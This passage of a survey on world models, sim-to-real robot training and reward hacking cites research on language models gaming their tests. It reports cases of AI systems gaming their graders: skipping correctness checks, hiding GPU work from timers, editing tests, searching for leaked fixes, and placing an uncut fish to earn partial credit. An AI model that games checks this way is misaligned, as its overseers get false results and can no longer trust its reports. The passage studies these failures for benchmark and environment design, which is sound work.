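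The released ensemble's disagreement ranked errors well but underestimated their size. Over 100 steps, its rank correlation with the actual error was 0.90, but only 4.6% of outcomes fell within the predicted range, compared with the 68% expected from an accurate estimate. The range was too narrow by a factor of 6.6 after one step and 31 after 100, so no single λ can correct it along a whole rollout. This is partly because the five predictors share 89% of their parameters, which limits how much their predictions can differ.

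### Better predictions and worse walking

Researchers often judge a world model by how well it predicts one step ahead. Singh found that this test can favour the wrong training method. He compared simulators trained to predict each step from the true previous state with simulators trained by running on their own predictions for eight steps, as Li and colleagues recommend. The first kind was slightly more accurate one step ahead but had 5.9 times the error of the second after 368 steps, because its training inputs had never contained its own errors.

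In the last experiment, Singh trained the released network a little further on data from the MuJoCo robot, producing 18 altered copies. All 18 predicted that robot's movements better than the original did, both one and eight steps ahead. But for 13 of the copies, most policies scored below 0.15 on a walking scale, which Singh counted as failure. Standing still scores 0.07 on that scale, and the original team's policy scores 0.94. Twenty small updates to the network at the original learning rate were enough to cause failure.

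The improvement was mostly in short-range predictions. Only two of the 18 copies predicted better 100 steps ahead, the length of the rollouts on which policies train. But one simulator that Singh trained from scratch was more accurate than the released network at 1, 8 and 100 steps, and the original team's policy still fell in 39% of its episodes inside it, compared with none inside the released network.

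Singh does not know why more accurate copies gave worse policies. The predictors in those copies often disagreed more, so the penalty for disagreement may have kept the policies from learning to walk. If so, the policies were not exploiting errors. The most useful check was to run a trusted walking policy inside each copy and see how well it walked. This ranked the copies better than prediction error did, though it may only have measured how far each copy had moved from the original. The check also requires a policy that can already walk.

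The audit covers one robot with one gait on flat ground, entirely in simulation. Singh trained policies only briefly, and even the two policies from the released network fell in 31% and 35% of episodes in a later test. No other group has repeated the work. The main statistical comparisons in the last experiment were inconclusive, so the 13 failures are only an observation about related copies of one network.

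The audit also shows a limit to reproducibility. Singh's version of the network matched the released code's output exactly, but no released file records what data the released network was trained on. Other researchers can therefore rerun that network but cannot reproduce its training.

### Policies trained in video world models

Since 2025, researchers have also trained policies inside large networks that generate video. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings. The task takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 practised in its world model, unlike OpenAI's earlier agent, which had practised in the game itself.

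Each training rollout starts from a recorded scene, and a penalty keeps the policy close to a copy that imitates the recorded players, much as OpenAI's penalty did. These features probably limit exploits because the policy spends more time in situations like those the model learned from. The policy collected the diamonds in the real game, so it cannot have depended entirely on errors in the model.

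Robot tasks have exposed a weakness similar to the missing falls in Singh's recording. *World-VLA-Loop* (2026) reports that video models are poor at simulating near misses, in which a small movement error makes the robot fail. If the model shows a success instead, the policy earns reward for the error. The project adds examples of near misses to the training data and has the model predict success or failure along with each video frame. It then feeds the policy's attempts back into the model's training and repeats the cycle. *WoVR* (2026) also updates the model as the policy changes. The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) explains such updates by noting that a fixed model fails most often in situations that only the changed policy reaches. Ha and Schmidhuber had suggested the same cycle in 2018 for tasks harder than their own.

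*HaWMPO* (2026) instead trains a second network to estimate how reliable each imagined rollout is, and gives doubtful ones less influence on the policy. It beat the methods it was compared with on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. However, the second network learns from warning signs its designers chose, such as inconsistent depth in the image, and may miss other kinds of errors.

Amigo and colleagues went furthest in using exploits to repair a model. They trained a policy entirely inside a video model to make a G1 humanoid grasp a box by its handle and lift it. In one exploit, the policy moved the robot's hand into a lifting pose and the box jumped into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and the box slid towards it.

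The team ran these policies on the real robot, where the box did not behave that way, then added recordings of the runs to the data and trained the model further. After seven rounds they had added 4.4 hours of recordings to the original 16.5 hours of data, and in the team's examples the box no longer moved by itself in the corrected model. People also explored the model through a virtual-reality headset to look for places where it behaved wrongly.

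The final policy lifted the box in 8 of 10 attempts on the real robot. A policy that only imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 7 of 10, too small a difference to establish which is better. The choice of video model mattered much more, since the policy failed all 10 attempts when the team replaced the large model with a smaller, less accurate one. The team does not report how often the policy succeeded before the repairs, so it is unclear how much the seven rounds contributed.

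Repairing the model's physics does not correct a bad reward. In another task, a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. Frames that resembled a demonstration earned a reward of 1, and frames with the cube in the goal earned 10. With episodes of 64 steps, the standard algorithm PPO learned to approach the cube and back away repeatedly to collect the smaller reward, much as the CoastRunners boat had collected its targets. Amigo and colleagues doubled the episode length for PPO, and the resulting policy reached the goal in 4 of 10 real-world attempts. Their own algorithm did not learn this behavior at either episode length and succeeded in 9 of 10.

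## Robots trained in simulation and run in the real world

Amigo and colleagues found faults in their video model by running its policies on a physical robot. Roboticists have checked hand-written simulators this way since the 1990s. To narrow the reality gap between simulator and robot, they have measured their robots more carefully, varied the simulator during training, or both.

### Too little noise and too much

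In *Artificial Life and Real Robots* (1992), Rodney Brooks called it "a near certainty" that programs written for simulated robots would fail on real ones. Real sensors return imprecise and sometimes wrong readings, and a real robot's movements are hard to simulate.

In *Noise and the reality gap*, Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey (1995) tested whether a careful simulation could avoid this. They worked at the University of Sussex, as Thompson did, and used the Khepera, a two-wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across with eight infrared sensors. They measured how its wheels and sensors behaved, fitted equations to the measurements and recorded how much the readings varied. They then evolved neural networks to control the simulated robot under three levels of random noise: none, the measured amount, and twice that amount.

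The robot had two tasks. In one, it had to cover as much ground as possible without hitting the walls or four cardboard cylinders. In the other, it had to approach a desk lamp. Jakobi and colleagues ran five evolutions for each task at each noise level, 30 in all, and loaded the results onto the real robot. They gave each network marks out of 10 for how well it behaved in simulation and for how closely the real robot's behaviour matched. These are the averages:

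| Noise in the simulator | Obstacles: quality | Obstacles: match | Lamp: quality | Lamp: match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 6.2 | 6.4 | 5.6 |
| As measured | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.8 | 7.8 |
| Twice as much | 4.8 | 6.8 | 5.8 | 5.4 |

The measured amount of noise gave the best match on both tasks. The averages are weak evidence, though, because each group had only five runs and Jakobi and colleagues themselves call the marks subjective. Two of the individual robots show more clearly what went wrong.

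One simulated robot that evolved without noise always turned exactly 90 degrees when it met a wall, so it could circle the room forever. Its network did not use the sensors on one side, which did not matter as long as every turn was exact. The real Khepera never turned by the same angle twice, and it drifted into objects on its blind side.

Too much simulated noise produced a different shortcut. One lamp-seeking network used a sensor on each side of the robot to drive the opposite wheel. When the robot faced the lamp directly, both sensors received too little light to drive the wheels together. With doubled noise in the simulator, random errors occasionally raised both readings at once, and the robot moved forward. The real sensors were less noisy, so the real robot jittered from side to side and sometimes backed into the wall. Its behavior scored 2 out of 10 for matching the simulation,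 the lowest score in the study.

Jakobi and colleagues concluded that simulation could work for simple cases, but expected it to become less practical as robots interacted with their surroundings in more complicated ways. They noted that the Khepera was probably much easier to simulate than most robots.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation goes further than doubling the noise in each reading, because it also changes the simulated robot and room. *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (Tobin, Fong and colleagues, 2017) used it to train a network to locate objects in camera images. The simulated scenes were covered in random, unrealistic textures, on the theory that a network trained on enough variety may treat the real world as "just another variation". The network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres after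 training only on simulated images.

Researchers apply the same idea to a robot's physics in five steps:

1. They build a simulator and calibrate it against the real robot. *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes this as the usual starting point, because the random settings need to cover the real ones.
2. They choose which properties to vary, such as friction, mass and the delay before a motor responds, and set a range for each.
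3. At the start of every episode, the program draws a new value from each range.
4. The learning algorithm adjusts the policy to raise its average score over all these draws.
5. The researchers run the policy on the real robot, often without training it any further.

The averaging in the fourth step works against simulation shortcuts. Suppose that a shortcut scores S in a share p of the settings and L in the rest, while the intended behaviour scores H in all of them. The shortcut has the higher average only if

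p > (H − L) ÷ (S − L)

Suppose a shortcut scores 100 points in settings where it works and 0 where it fails, while the intended behaviour averages 20. The shortcut scores higher on average only if it works in more than a fifth of the settings. In an ordinary simulator with one fixed setting where it works, it outscores the intended behaviour by 100 to 20. But if the shortcut needs a friction value within 0.02 of 1.0, and training draws friction evenly from 0.5 to 1.5, it works in only 4% of settings and averages 4 points, so training favours the intended behaviour.

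A policy with memory could still work out the friction from how the robot responds and use the shortcut only when it works. This policy would average 23.2 points, a small gain over 20, but it would be much harder to learn.

Randomising the simulator's physics does not prevent a shortcut that works at every setting. OpenAI's seekers could have surfed on boxes under a wide range of frictions and masses, because the force that moved them did not depend on contact with the floor. An arm that earned reward for flipping a Lego brick would have earned it whether the brick was heavy or light.

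### OpenAI's robot hand

Choosing the ranges by hand takes a lot of work. OpenAI had trained a robot hand to turn a block in 2018, after months of adjusting the ranges and testing the results on the robot. Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, automated this. Their method, automatic domain randomisation, gives every property a single value at first, measured from the real robot where possible. It then widens the ranges as the policy improves:

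1. The program picks one property and fixes it at the top or bottom of its current range. It draws the others at random.
2. It runs the policy and records the score.
3. Once it has enough scores for that end of the range, it averages them. It moves the end outwards if the average is above an upper threshold, and inwards if the average is below a lower one.

By the end of training, simulated gravity varied from 6 to 14 metres per second squared, and the width of the Rubik's cube from 49 to 66 millimetres.

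The team first compared methods on the block. The hand had to turn it to one target position after another, up to 50 in a row, and a trial ended early if the hand dropped the block or took too long. Each policy had 500 trials in simulation and 10 on the real hand. These are the average numbers of targets reached for three of the seven policies tested:

| How the team set the ranges | Simulation | Real hand |
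|---|---|---|
| By hand | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatically, with the same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatically, with much longer training | 46.7 | 32.0 |

The policy with hand-set ranges did slightly better in simulation than an equally trained policy with automatically set ranges, but only a fifth as well on the robot. It had an advantage in simulation because the test used the ranges it had trained on. Across all seven policies, the averages Akkaya and colleagues report give a correlation of about 0.69 between simulated and real scores, but the policy with hand-set ranges came third in simulation and sixth on the robot.

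The network that located the cube in camera images had an even larger reality gap. When trained without randomisation, its average error in the cube's orientation was 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones, compared with 6.5 and 7.8 degrees when trained with randomisation. A researcher who tested only on simulated images would therefore have chosen the network that did far worse on real images.

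For the Rubik's cube, ordinary software chose the moves, and the policy had to carry them out by turning the cube over and rotating its top face. In each trial, the hand had to scramble a solved cube with a fixed sequence of 43 steps, which the team considered as hard as solving it. The best policy completed the sequence in 2 of 10 trials and at least half of it in 6. It used a cube with internal sensors that reported the angle of each face. When the cameras had to supply those angles too, the hand reached the halfway point in 2 trials and never finished.

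Two successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate between about 3% and 56%. The improvement over hand-set ranges is clearer, because the policy trained with them averaged fewer than 2 steps, while the best policy averaged almost 27.

The team also studied how the policy coped with a cube it had never handled. In simulation, the policy took about 5.6 seconds to turn the cube over the first time and eventually about 4 seconds. Wiping its memory partway through made the next turn slower. A small network that read only the memory could predict whether the cube was larger or smaller than average more than 80% of the time, although nobody had trained the policy to record this. The policy had evidently learned to tolerate a range of settings and also to estimate some of the physics as it went along.

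### ANYmal's learned motor model

Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), at ETH Zurich and Intel, put more effort into making the simulator accurate. In *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, they trained policies for ANYmal, a four-legged robot the size of a medium dog and a forerunner of the ANYmal D in Singh's audit. Standard physics describes its rigid legs well, but its 12 motors are much harder to simulate because each has a spring, its own control software and several sources of delay.

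The team recorded data from the motors while the robot moved its feet up and down at various speeds and a person pushed it. The 12 identical motors each supplied 400 samples a second, so under four minutes of movement produced more than a million. The team then trained a small neural network to predict a motor's torque from its speed and its position error, the gap between its actual and commanded positions. The network used the current values and those from 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. The simulator used this network for the motors and ordinary equations for everything else.

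To test whether the network mattered, Hwangbo and colleagues trained two other policies the same way but with different motor models. One model assumed that motors respond instantly and perfectly. The other used the motors' real control software and measured properties, and the team spent more than a week tuning it. Under both policies, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing one step.

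The policy trained with the learned motor model walked for five minutes without a failure. When it followed random commands, its average speed error was 0.143 metres per second, compared with 0.231 for the best existing controller. Another policy ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% above the robot's previous record and close to the 1.58 it reached in simulation. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine starting positions tested, including one almost upside down.

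The motor network resembles a world model of a single component, and it too became somewhat less accurate when the trained policies moved the robot in new ways. Its average torque error was 0.74 newton metres on held-out recordings like those it had learned from and 0.97 on recordings of the trained policies. The model that assumed perfect motors had errors of 3.55 and 5.74 on the same recordings. Singh's policies trained in networks that had to predict the whole robot, including falls that the recordings did not contain, whereas the ANYmal simulator used equations of physics that still applied when the robot fell over.

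Hwangbo and colleagues also used some randomisation. They trained on 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and moving their centres of mass by up to 2 centimetres. They describe improving a simulator as cumbersome and often impossible, and say that randomising it can reduce performance, so researchers usually combine the two.

### The costs of randomisation

Averaging over many simulated settings removes shortcuts, but it can also remove good behaviour. Suppose a robot can walk at 1.2 metres per second in every setting, or run at 1.5 but fall in 30% of them. If a fall counts as zero, running averages 1.05, so training selects walking, even though the robot may have been able to run safely on the real floor. A policy with memory can speed up once it has detected enough grip, but wider ranges of settings still leave it with more to infer about its surroundings.

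When Akkaya and colleagues trained new policies with fixed ranges, the policies with the widest ranges also learned most slowly. They suspect that a hard enough task with wide enough ranges would be impossible to learn from scratch.

OpenAI's training is hard to reproduce because the company trained its best policies for months and kept changing the simulator, the network and the settings as it went. It rarely started again, because it would have lost weeks or months of progress. The Rubik's cube training used 64 graphics processors and 920 other machines, and accumulated about 13,000 years of simulated experience. A recorded seed can repeat the random draws exactly, but another laboratory would also have to repeat the changes and the computation. These problems come from the scale of the project, and no experiment here isolates the effect of randomisation on reproducibility.

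The hardware caused a separate problem. In 2019 OpenAI reran its 2018 block policy on the current version of the robot, and the same network averaged 4.0 targets, down from 18.8. Between the two tests, the team had extended the rubber on the fingertips, rerouted cables and replaced worn parts. *Reproducibility of Machine Learning* (Albertoni, Colantonio and colleagues, 2023) reserves "repeatability" for a team's ability to get its own result again with the same set-up. OpenAI still had the same laboratory and model of hand, but its set-up had changed.

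ANYmal's policies were less sensitive to hardware changes. They kept working for more than three months while the team added about 2 kilograms to the robot and fitted a motor unit with a spring three times as stiff. This doesn't show that an accurate motor model makes a policy more robust than wide randomisation does, because such changes may disrupt walking less than they disrupt handling a block.

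### Shared robots and checked simulators

One way to deal with differences between laboratories is to test every policy on several robots in different places. RoboArena, a 2025 project, does this with a network of robot stations. Developers keep a policy on their own computers, and a station runs it against another policy in a blind comparison. Sedlacek, Yefanov and colleagues (2025), in *REALM*, welcome the approach but point out that the stations do not systematically vary one condition at a time, and that their set-ups change often, which makes a result hard to reproduce. Fung and colleagues see the same problem with reproducibility in hardware benchmarks generally.

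REALM, released in December 2025, is a simulator that its developers checked against a real robot arm. They first replayed recorded movements of the real arm in simulation. Let q be the arm's seven joint angles at one moment. The team adjusted 14 numbers, the friction and inertia of each joint, to reduce

total error = sum of ‖q(real) − q(simulated)‖²

over every moment of three recordings. They also built a simulated copy of a scene in their laboratory.

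They then tested three vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce robot movements. The models attempted seven tasks in both the real and the simulated scene. They varied the conditions in five ways, such as moving the camera or changing an object's mass, and collected nearly 800 pairs of real and simulated attempts. Each attempt earned partial credit for every stage it completed. For putting an object into a container, the five equally weighted stages were reaching the object, grasping it, lifting it, bringing it close to the container and getting it inside.

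Sedlacek and colleagues report a strong correlation between real and simulated progress, with p < 0.001 overall and for each kind of change. The p-value alone is a poor measure of the correlation's strength, since 800 independent pairs would reach that level with a correlation of only about 0.12. There is stronger evidence in the scores themselves, which were close to the real ones in simulation, and in the ranking of the policies, which was mostly the same in simulation as on the robot. The team's measure of ranking errors, based on pairs in which one policy wins in simulation but not in reality, was low.

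The team could then run about 4,000 simulated attempts per model, covering 15 kinds of change. The models performed worst with objects they had never seen.

However, all three models had learned from recordings of real robots, not in REALM, so they could not have learned to exploit its faults. OpenAI's hand policies had trained in simulation, and a policy could rank third in the simulator but sixth on the robot. REALM's validation supports using it to test models trained elsewhere. Developers who trained policies in REALM would need to compare it with the real arm again.

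### Simulators built and audited by AI agents

Calibrating a simulator for one robot arm takes expert work, and most physical jobs have no simulator. In *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (October 2026), Aggarwal and Welleck had AI coding agents build 25 simulators for jobs such as welding, pouring wine and folding laundry. The agents wrote code for physical effects that existing engines lack, including the way trapped air makes a wine bottle glug.

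An agent simply asked for a simulator might replace missing physics with an animation, adjust numbers until the result looked right, or report behaviour it had never checked. Aggarwal and Welleck therefore had four other agents audit each simulator. In each of three rounds, the auditors read the code, reran the measurements and listed faults for the first agent to repair. One auditor tried to break the simulator using only commands a robot could legally give. All the agents used the same model, Claude Opus 5.5.

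In the welding simulator, the physics engine moved a loose bracket, but the heat code and the rendering code each kept a copy of the bracket in its original place. The welding arc therefore heated and joined a bracket that was no longer there. Someone watching the simulation might not have noticed the fault, because the picture also showed the bracket in its old position and the weld could have looked normal. A policy trained from the camera images could have learned to weld empty space.

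The agent that tried to break the simulators found a real defect in about three quarters of them. In a football simulator, a ball pushed into the turf shot back out at high speed, much as Cheney's soft robots had shot out of the ground. The agent that built the simulators then repaired each defect and replayed the same commands to confirm the fix. Lehman and colleagues had advised researchers to examine their own set-ups as an adversary would, and here software did this before training began.

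Other auditors examined the scoring code. In a barcode-scanning task, an untouched shelf scored higher than a partly scanned one because most of the checks tested only that nothing had gone wrong. The football code counted some valid goals as misses when the ball passed just inside a post.

The finished scoring code also withstood at least one attempt to game it. In a fish-filleting task, the robot had to put the bones and meat in separate pans. Claude Opus 5.5, now controlling the robot, predicted that the code would check only the bones, so it put the whole uncut fish in the bone pan to try to get partial credit. The code also measured the meat in that pan and gave no credit.

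The evidence that these simulators are realistic varies in quality. Some of it comes from real measurements, such as the rate at which a wine bottle empties. Aggarwal and Welleck also compared each simulator with the strongest earlier one for the same kind of interaction, and the new simulators won 76% of the comparisons on physics. But the judge was again Claude Opus 5.5, the model that had built the new simulators. It was not told which simulator was which, but it might repeat the mistakes about how materials behave that it made when building them.

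Aggarwal and Welleck also used two tasks in one simulator, both involving opening a gift box, to train a smaller model that sees only camera images and the robot's own joint readings. Its success rate rose from 0% to 53%, and was 55% in the same simulator when the objects' positions, the scene's appearance and the physics settings differed from those in training. They say the model could "in principle" run on a real robot, but their main results include no hardware trial and no correlation between simulated and real scores.

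## Language models trained and tested in software environments

Coding environments avoid much of the reality gap because a program that a language model writes on a test computer is a real program, unlike a simulated welding arc, which only imitates a real one. These environments still need code to check whether the model has done the job, and this code can be wrong, like the success check in NetHack that accepted a hallucinated Oracle.

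### From a software project to a reward

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual way to build such an environment. The builders pick a bug already fixed in a public software project. They copy the project's repository, which holds its files and a record of every change, into a container (an isolated, disposable computing environment) and restore the files to their state before the fix. The task is the original bug report, and the score comes from hidden tests that fail on the old code and pass on the repaired code.

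The language model is the policy. At each step it reads the conversation so far and replies, often with a command to open a file or run a program. A harness, which serves the same purpose as a game's wrapper, executes the command and adds the output to the conversation. When the model replies without a command, the episode ends and the environment runs the tests. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise.

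Tests grade the work without human judges, so model developers can train on very large numbers of tasks. But the tests cover only what their writers thought to check. A model may pass by deleting a test, or by writing code that recognises the test's input and returns the expected answer. It may also find the fix written by the software's developers, because restoring the files to an earlier state does not erase later changes from the version history, which the environment's builders have to remove separately.

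### Fast programs for graphics processors

A kernel is a short program that runs on a GPU, the kind of chip that runs most neural networks. Fast kernels save a lot of computing time, and few people can write them. Speed also looks easy to score. KernelBench, a widely used benchmark, contains 250 calculations written in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks. For each one, the model has to write a program that gives the same results faster, usually in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming GPUs.

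The benchmark runs both versions on random inputs and checks that their outputs agree within a tolerance. It then calculates

speed-up = time taken by the original ÷ time taken by the new program

so a program that takes half as long scores 2.

On 20 February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for this task, described in *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025). It used existing language models without further training. The models first translated each calculation into CUDA. In each round of an evolutionary search, they then received up to five correct programs, ordered from slowest to fastest, and wrote new ones, which the system tested. The system matched or beat the original's speed on 186 of the 250 tasks, with a median speed-up of 1.52 on those 186. A few programs ran more than 50 times faster. The publicity focused on the largest speed-ups, as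 in the Hackster article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*.

Within days, people who ran the published programs found that some of the gains were false. One user measured a threefold slowdown, according to Kowatek's *Sakana walks back claims*, a repost of a TechCrunch report. Lucas Beyer of OpenAI pointed to a subtle error in the code. In a correction transcribed in Scrapbox's *AI CUDA Engineer*, Sakana thanked a user called main_horse for testing the programs and explained that the system had sometimes skipped the correctness check by exploiting a memory fault in Sakana's evaluation code. The system had also exploited flaws in the benchmark's tasks. Sakana apologised, strengthened its tests and promised a revised paper. Its chief executive, David Ha, said the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100%, according to Techmeme's *Sakana CEO David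 Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*, which relays a Nikkei Asia report.

A program that avoids the correctness check doesn't have to do the calculation, so it can be almost arbitrarily fast. The search probably spread the problem, because it used the fastest passing programs as examples for the next ones. Feldt warned in 1998 that one error in the evaluation software affects every program a search produces.

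### Correct answers on flawed tasks

The revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), tested a newer version of the system on 200 of the tasks. The average speed-up was 3.13×, but it fell to 1.49× when the team excluded flawed tasks, which made up more than a third of the set. In some of the flawed tasks, every output lay between −0.01 and 0.01, so a program that always returned zero would pass any check that tolerated errors of that size. In others, the original PyTorch code was inefficient.

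One of the wasteful tasks multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, whose entries are all zero except along the diagonal. The original code performs the full multiplication, while the new program skips the zeros and runs 51 times faster. Another task includes a step that applies the softmax function to a single number x, which always gives eˣ ÷ eˣ = 1. The new program uses the constant 1 instead and runs 124 times faster.

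Both programs give correct answers, and a good engineer would make the same changes. The changes count as gaming only if the score is meant to measure skill at programming GPUs, because the speed-ups depend mostly on how bad the original code was. Researchers disagree about such cases. Sakana's first paper listed diagonal multiplication among its best results, but its revised paper excluded the task as contaminated. *CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a 64-fold speed-up on the same task as an achievement of its own system.

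Sakana also released a benchmark, robust-kbench, which tests each program with several input sizes and starting values. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its results with programs from Sakana's public archive, but first excludes any that a review classes as gaming.

### A clock that missed part of the work

Unlike Sakana, Li and colleagues trained their model by reinforcement learning, with the speed-up as its reward. A GPU can work through several queues of instructions, called streams, at the same time. KernelBench timed only the main stream. During training, the model learned to write programs that created extra streams and did the work there.

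Suppose the original program takes 10 milliseconds and the new one also takes 10, but does 9.5 milliseconds of its work on a second stream. The clock records 0.5 milliseconds, and the new program earns a reward of 20 for no improvement. Li and colleagues found that 82 of their 250 programs exploited the clock in this way, which produced a false 18-fold speed-up overall. They changed the code so that the clock waits for every stream to finish, which would reduce the reward in the example to 1.

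The model found other exploits too:

- Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the correctness check read it, after the clock had stopped. GitHub users spotted this one. The team now rejects any output that is not an ordinary array already stored in memory.
- Some programs made the problem smaller, for instance by processing fewer examples at once. The instructions to the model now forbid this.
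- Some programs saved an earlier answer and returned it when a new input occupied the same place in memory. The old answer was wrong, but occasionally close enough to pass. The instructions forbid this as well.

Li and colleagues also tried to limit the damage from exploits they had not yet found. When a reward jumps sharply, a second model examines the program, with the three most similar known exploits for comparison. The training code also converts each reward r into

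(r − average reward) ÷ standard deviation

and limits the result to between −1.5 and 1.5. A false speed-up of 18 then counts for no more than any other result 1.5 standard deviations above average. The team explains the limit by saying that a 1.5-fold speed-up is already significant, which is an odd reason, because the formula counts standard deviations and not speed-ups.

They controlled carefully for random variation by timing each program for 30 minutes and repeating suspiciously large results on another GPU. Repeating the measurements could not have exposed the extra streams, because the faulty clock would have given the same false time on every machine.

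After the repairs, the average speed-up was 3.12 and the median 1.42. The average depends heavily on a few tasks. The two largest speed-ups among the simpler tasks, 120 and 65.8, add about 0.7 to it.

Similar problems recurred in other projects. In *Kevin* (2025), a small model often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace. The researchers reasoned that when a model can't solve a task, copied answers may be the only ones that earn any reward, so training reinforces them. They switched to a stronger model and gave zero reward to answers that still used PyTorch's functions. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of hack, including programs that run a new kernel and ignore its result. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) again reports work hidden from the timer, and checks for it.

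The models can still write fast programs. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes three award-winning entries, written entirely by coding agents, in a contest with 245 submissions.

### How often models game tests

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures gaming by giving models impossible tasks. It alters tests to contradict the written instructions, for example by expecting 5 from a function that should return 4. The models could read and edit the tests, but the instructions told them to leave the tests unchanged and to stop if a test was wrong, so any pass broke the instructions and could be counted as gaming. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short, self-contained problems with one wrong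 value, it passed only 2.9%.

On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 gamed the tests 92% of the time under the loosest instructions and 1% under the strictest. On real projects, stricter wording reduced the rate only from 66% to 54%, but letting the model flag a faulty task and quit cut it to 9%. Hiding the tests reduced gaming to almost nothing, since a model cannot fit its code to a false answer it has not seen.

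Agents may see an impossible task as a broken one that needs repair, so these rates may not apply to ordinary work. Other studies leave the task solvable and add a shortcut. *BAITBENCH* (2026) did this with machine-learning tasks and compared 552 pairs of runs, with and without an instruction to produce valid results. Agents took the shortcut in 61% of runs without the instruction (337) and 56% with it (309). The instruction had a larger effect on what they wrote about the shortcut. In pairs where the agent took the shortcut both times, it acknowledged that the result was invalid in 26.5% of runs with the instruction and 9.7% without it.

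*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) found much lower rates, from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. A single model's rate can also vary widely between sets of tasks. The research group METR found that OpenAI's o3 gamed the task in 30.4% of its runs on one set and 0.7% on another, possibly because o3 could see the scoring code in the first set.

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) tested nine agents in ten kinds of work. Each task implied that the agent should work independently, but left a clue to a forbidden source of help. Average cheating rates across the ten categories ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. In the software category, an agent cheated if it looked for the software developers' existing fix. GPT-6 Sol never did so, yet its overall rate was 72%. The model's developers may have trained it to avoid the best-known exploit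 without changing its behaviour elsewhere, although the benchmark does not test this.

### Newer models and harder tasks

Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026), in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*, looked for gaming in 3,810 runs that had passed one of five existing benchmarks. Language models judged each run, and counted it as a violation only with evidence of a specific exploit, of intent and of an effect on the grade. Two of the researchers labelled 39 runs by hand. They agreed with each other on 31, and the automatic judges matched them on all 31. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, the results were:

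| Model | Tasks compared | Tasks with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 49 | 12 (24%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 49 | 36 (73%) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36 | 4 (11%) |
| GPT-5.1 | 104 | 2 (2%) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 104 | 71 (68%) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96 | 0 (0%) |

Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of modern models can make specification gaming worse. The rise in gaming up to Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol fits that view, but the newest models gamed less often. Fable 5.1's rate was lower partly because it no longer passed some tasks. However, Fable 5 had gamed 67% of the 36 tasks that Fable 5.1 did pass. Luo and colleagues do not attribute the drop to better alignment, because they did not give every model the same access to the internet and the projects' histories. The newest models may have had fewer chances to cheat.

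The environment clearly matters. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of research ability, found no gaming in the official submissions of Fable 5.1 or GPT-6 Astra, and gives part of the credit to careful instructions and task design. The same two models had overall cheating rates of 46% and 47% in *CheatBench*, which planted temptations on purpose. (The auditor in *TasteVal* was itself a language model, so it may have missed some cases.)

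Gui deleted later changes from the repositories and blocked the network so that models could not look up the answers, then counted their attempts to do so. On 20 difficult tasks from three large projects, nearly every model still searched for the answer. Gui concludes that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked answers. This explanation is plausible, but Gui did not train any models to test it. The count also includes some actions that can be innocent, such as listing the software installed on the machine.

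### Benchmarks that an agent can pass without doing the task

Luo and colleagues summarise two projects in which other researchers attacked the benchmarks directly. BenchJack, an automated auditing system, scored almost perfectly on nine of ten agent benchmarks without solving the tasks. The second project examined 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks and found that an attacking agent given only the task description could cheat on 16% of them. It then used one agent to attack the scoring code, another to repair it, and a third to confirm that legitimate solutions still passed. On KernelBench, this reduced the attacker's success rate from 62% to zero.

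These results show what a benchmark permits but, unlike the audit of recorded runs, not what models actually did. A leaderboard may therefore be fairly accurate even when its benchmark is easy to cheat, but nobody can tell from the scores alone.

Repairs can fail in ways that are hard to notice. For one SWE-Bench Pro task, Luo and colleagues blocked the recorded route to a hidden test and confirmed that the old commands no longer worked. But a readable copy remained elsewhere in the container, and an agent read it in one of seven new attempts. Sims could tell whether he had fixed his simulator by replaying an exploit, but replay is a weaker check when an agent can look for another route. Luo and colleagues therefore also run new attempts after each repair.

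The same leaks affect training. Luo and colleagues note that DeepSeek reported agents looking for answers in unintended ways during its reinforcement learning. They also note that the developers of another model, MiMo-V2.6, use a dedicated agent to search training environments for leaks.

### Frozen copies and live sites

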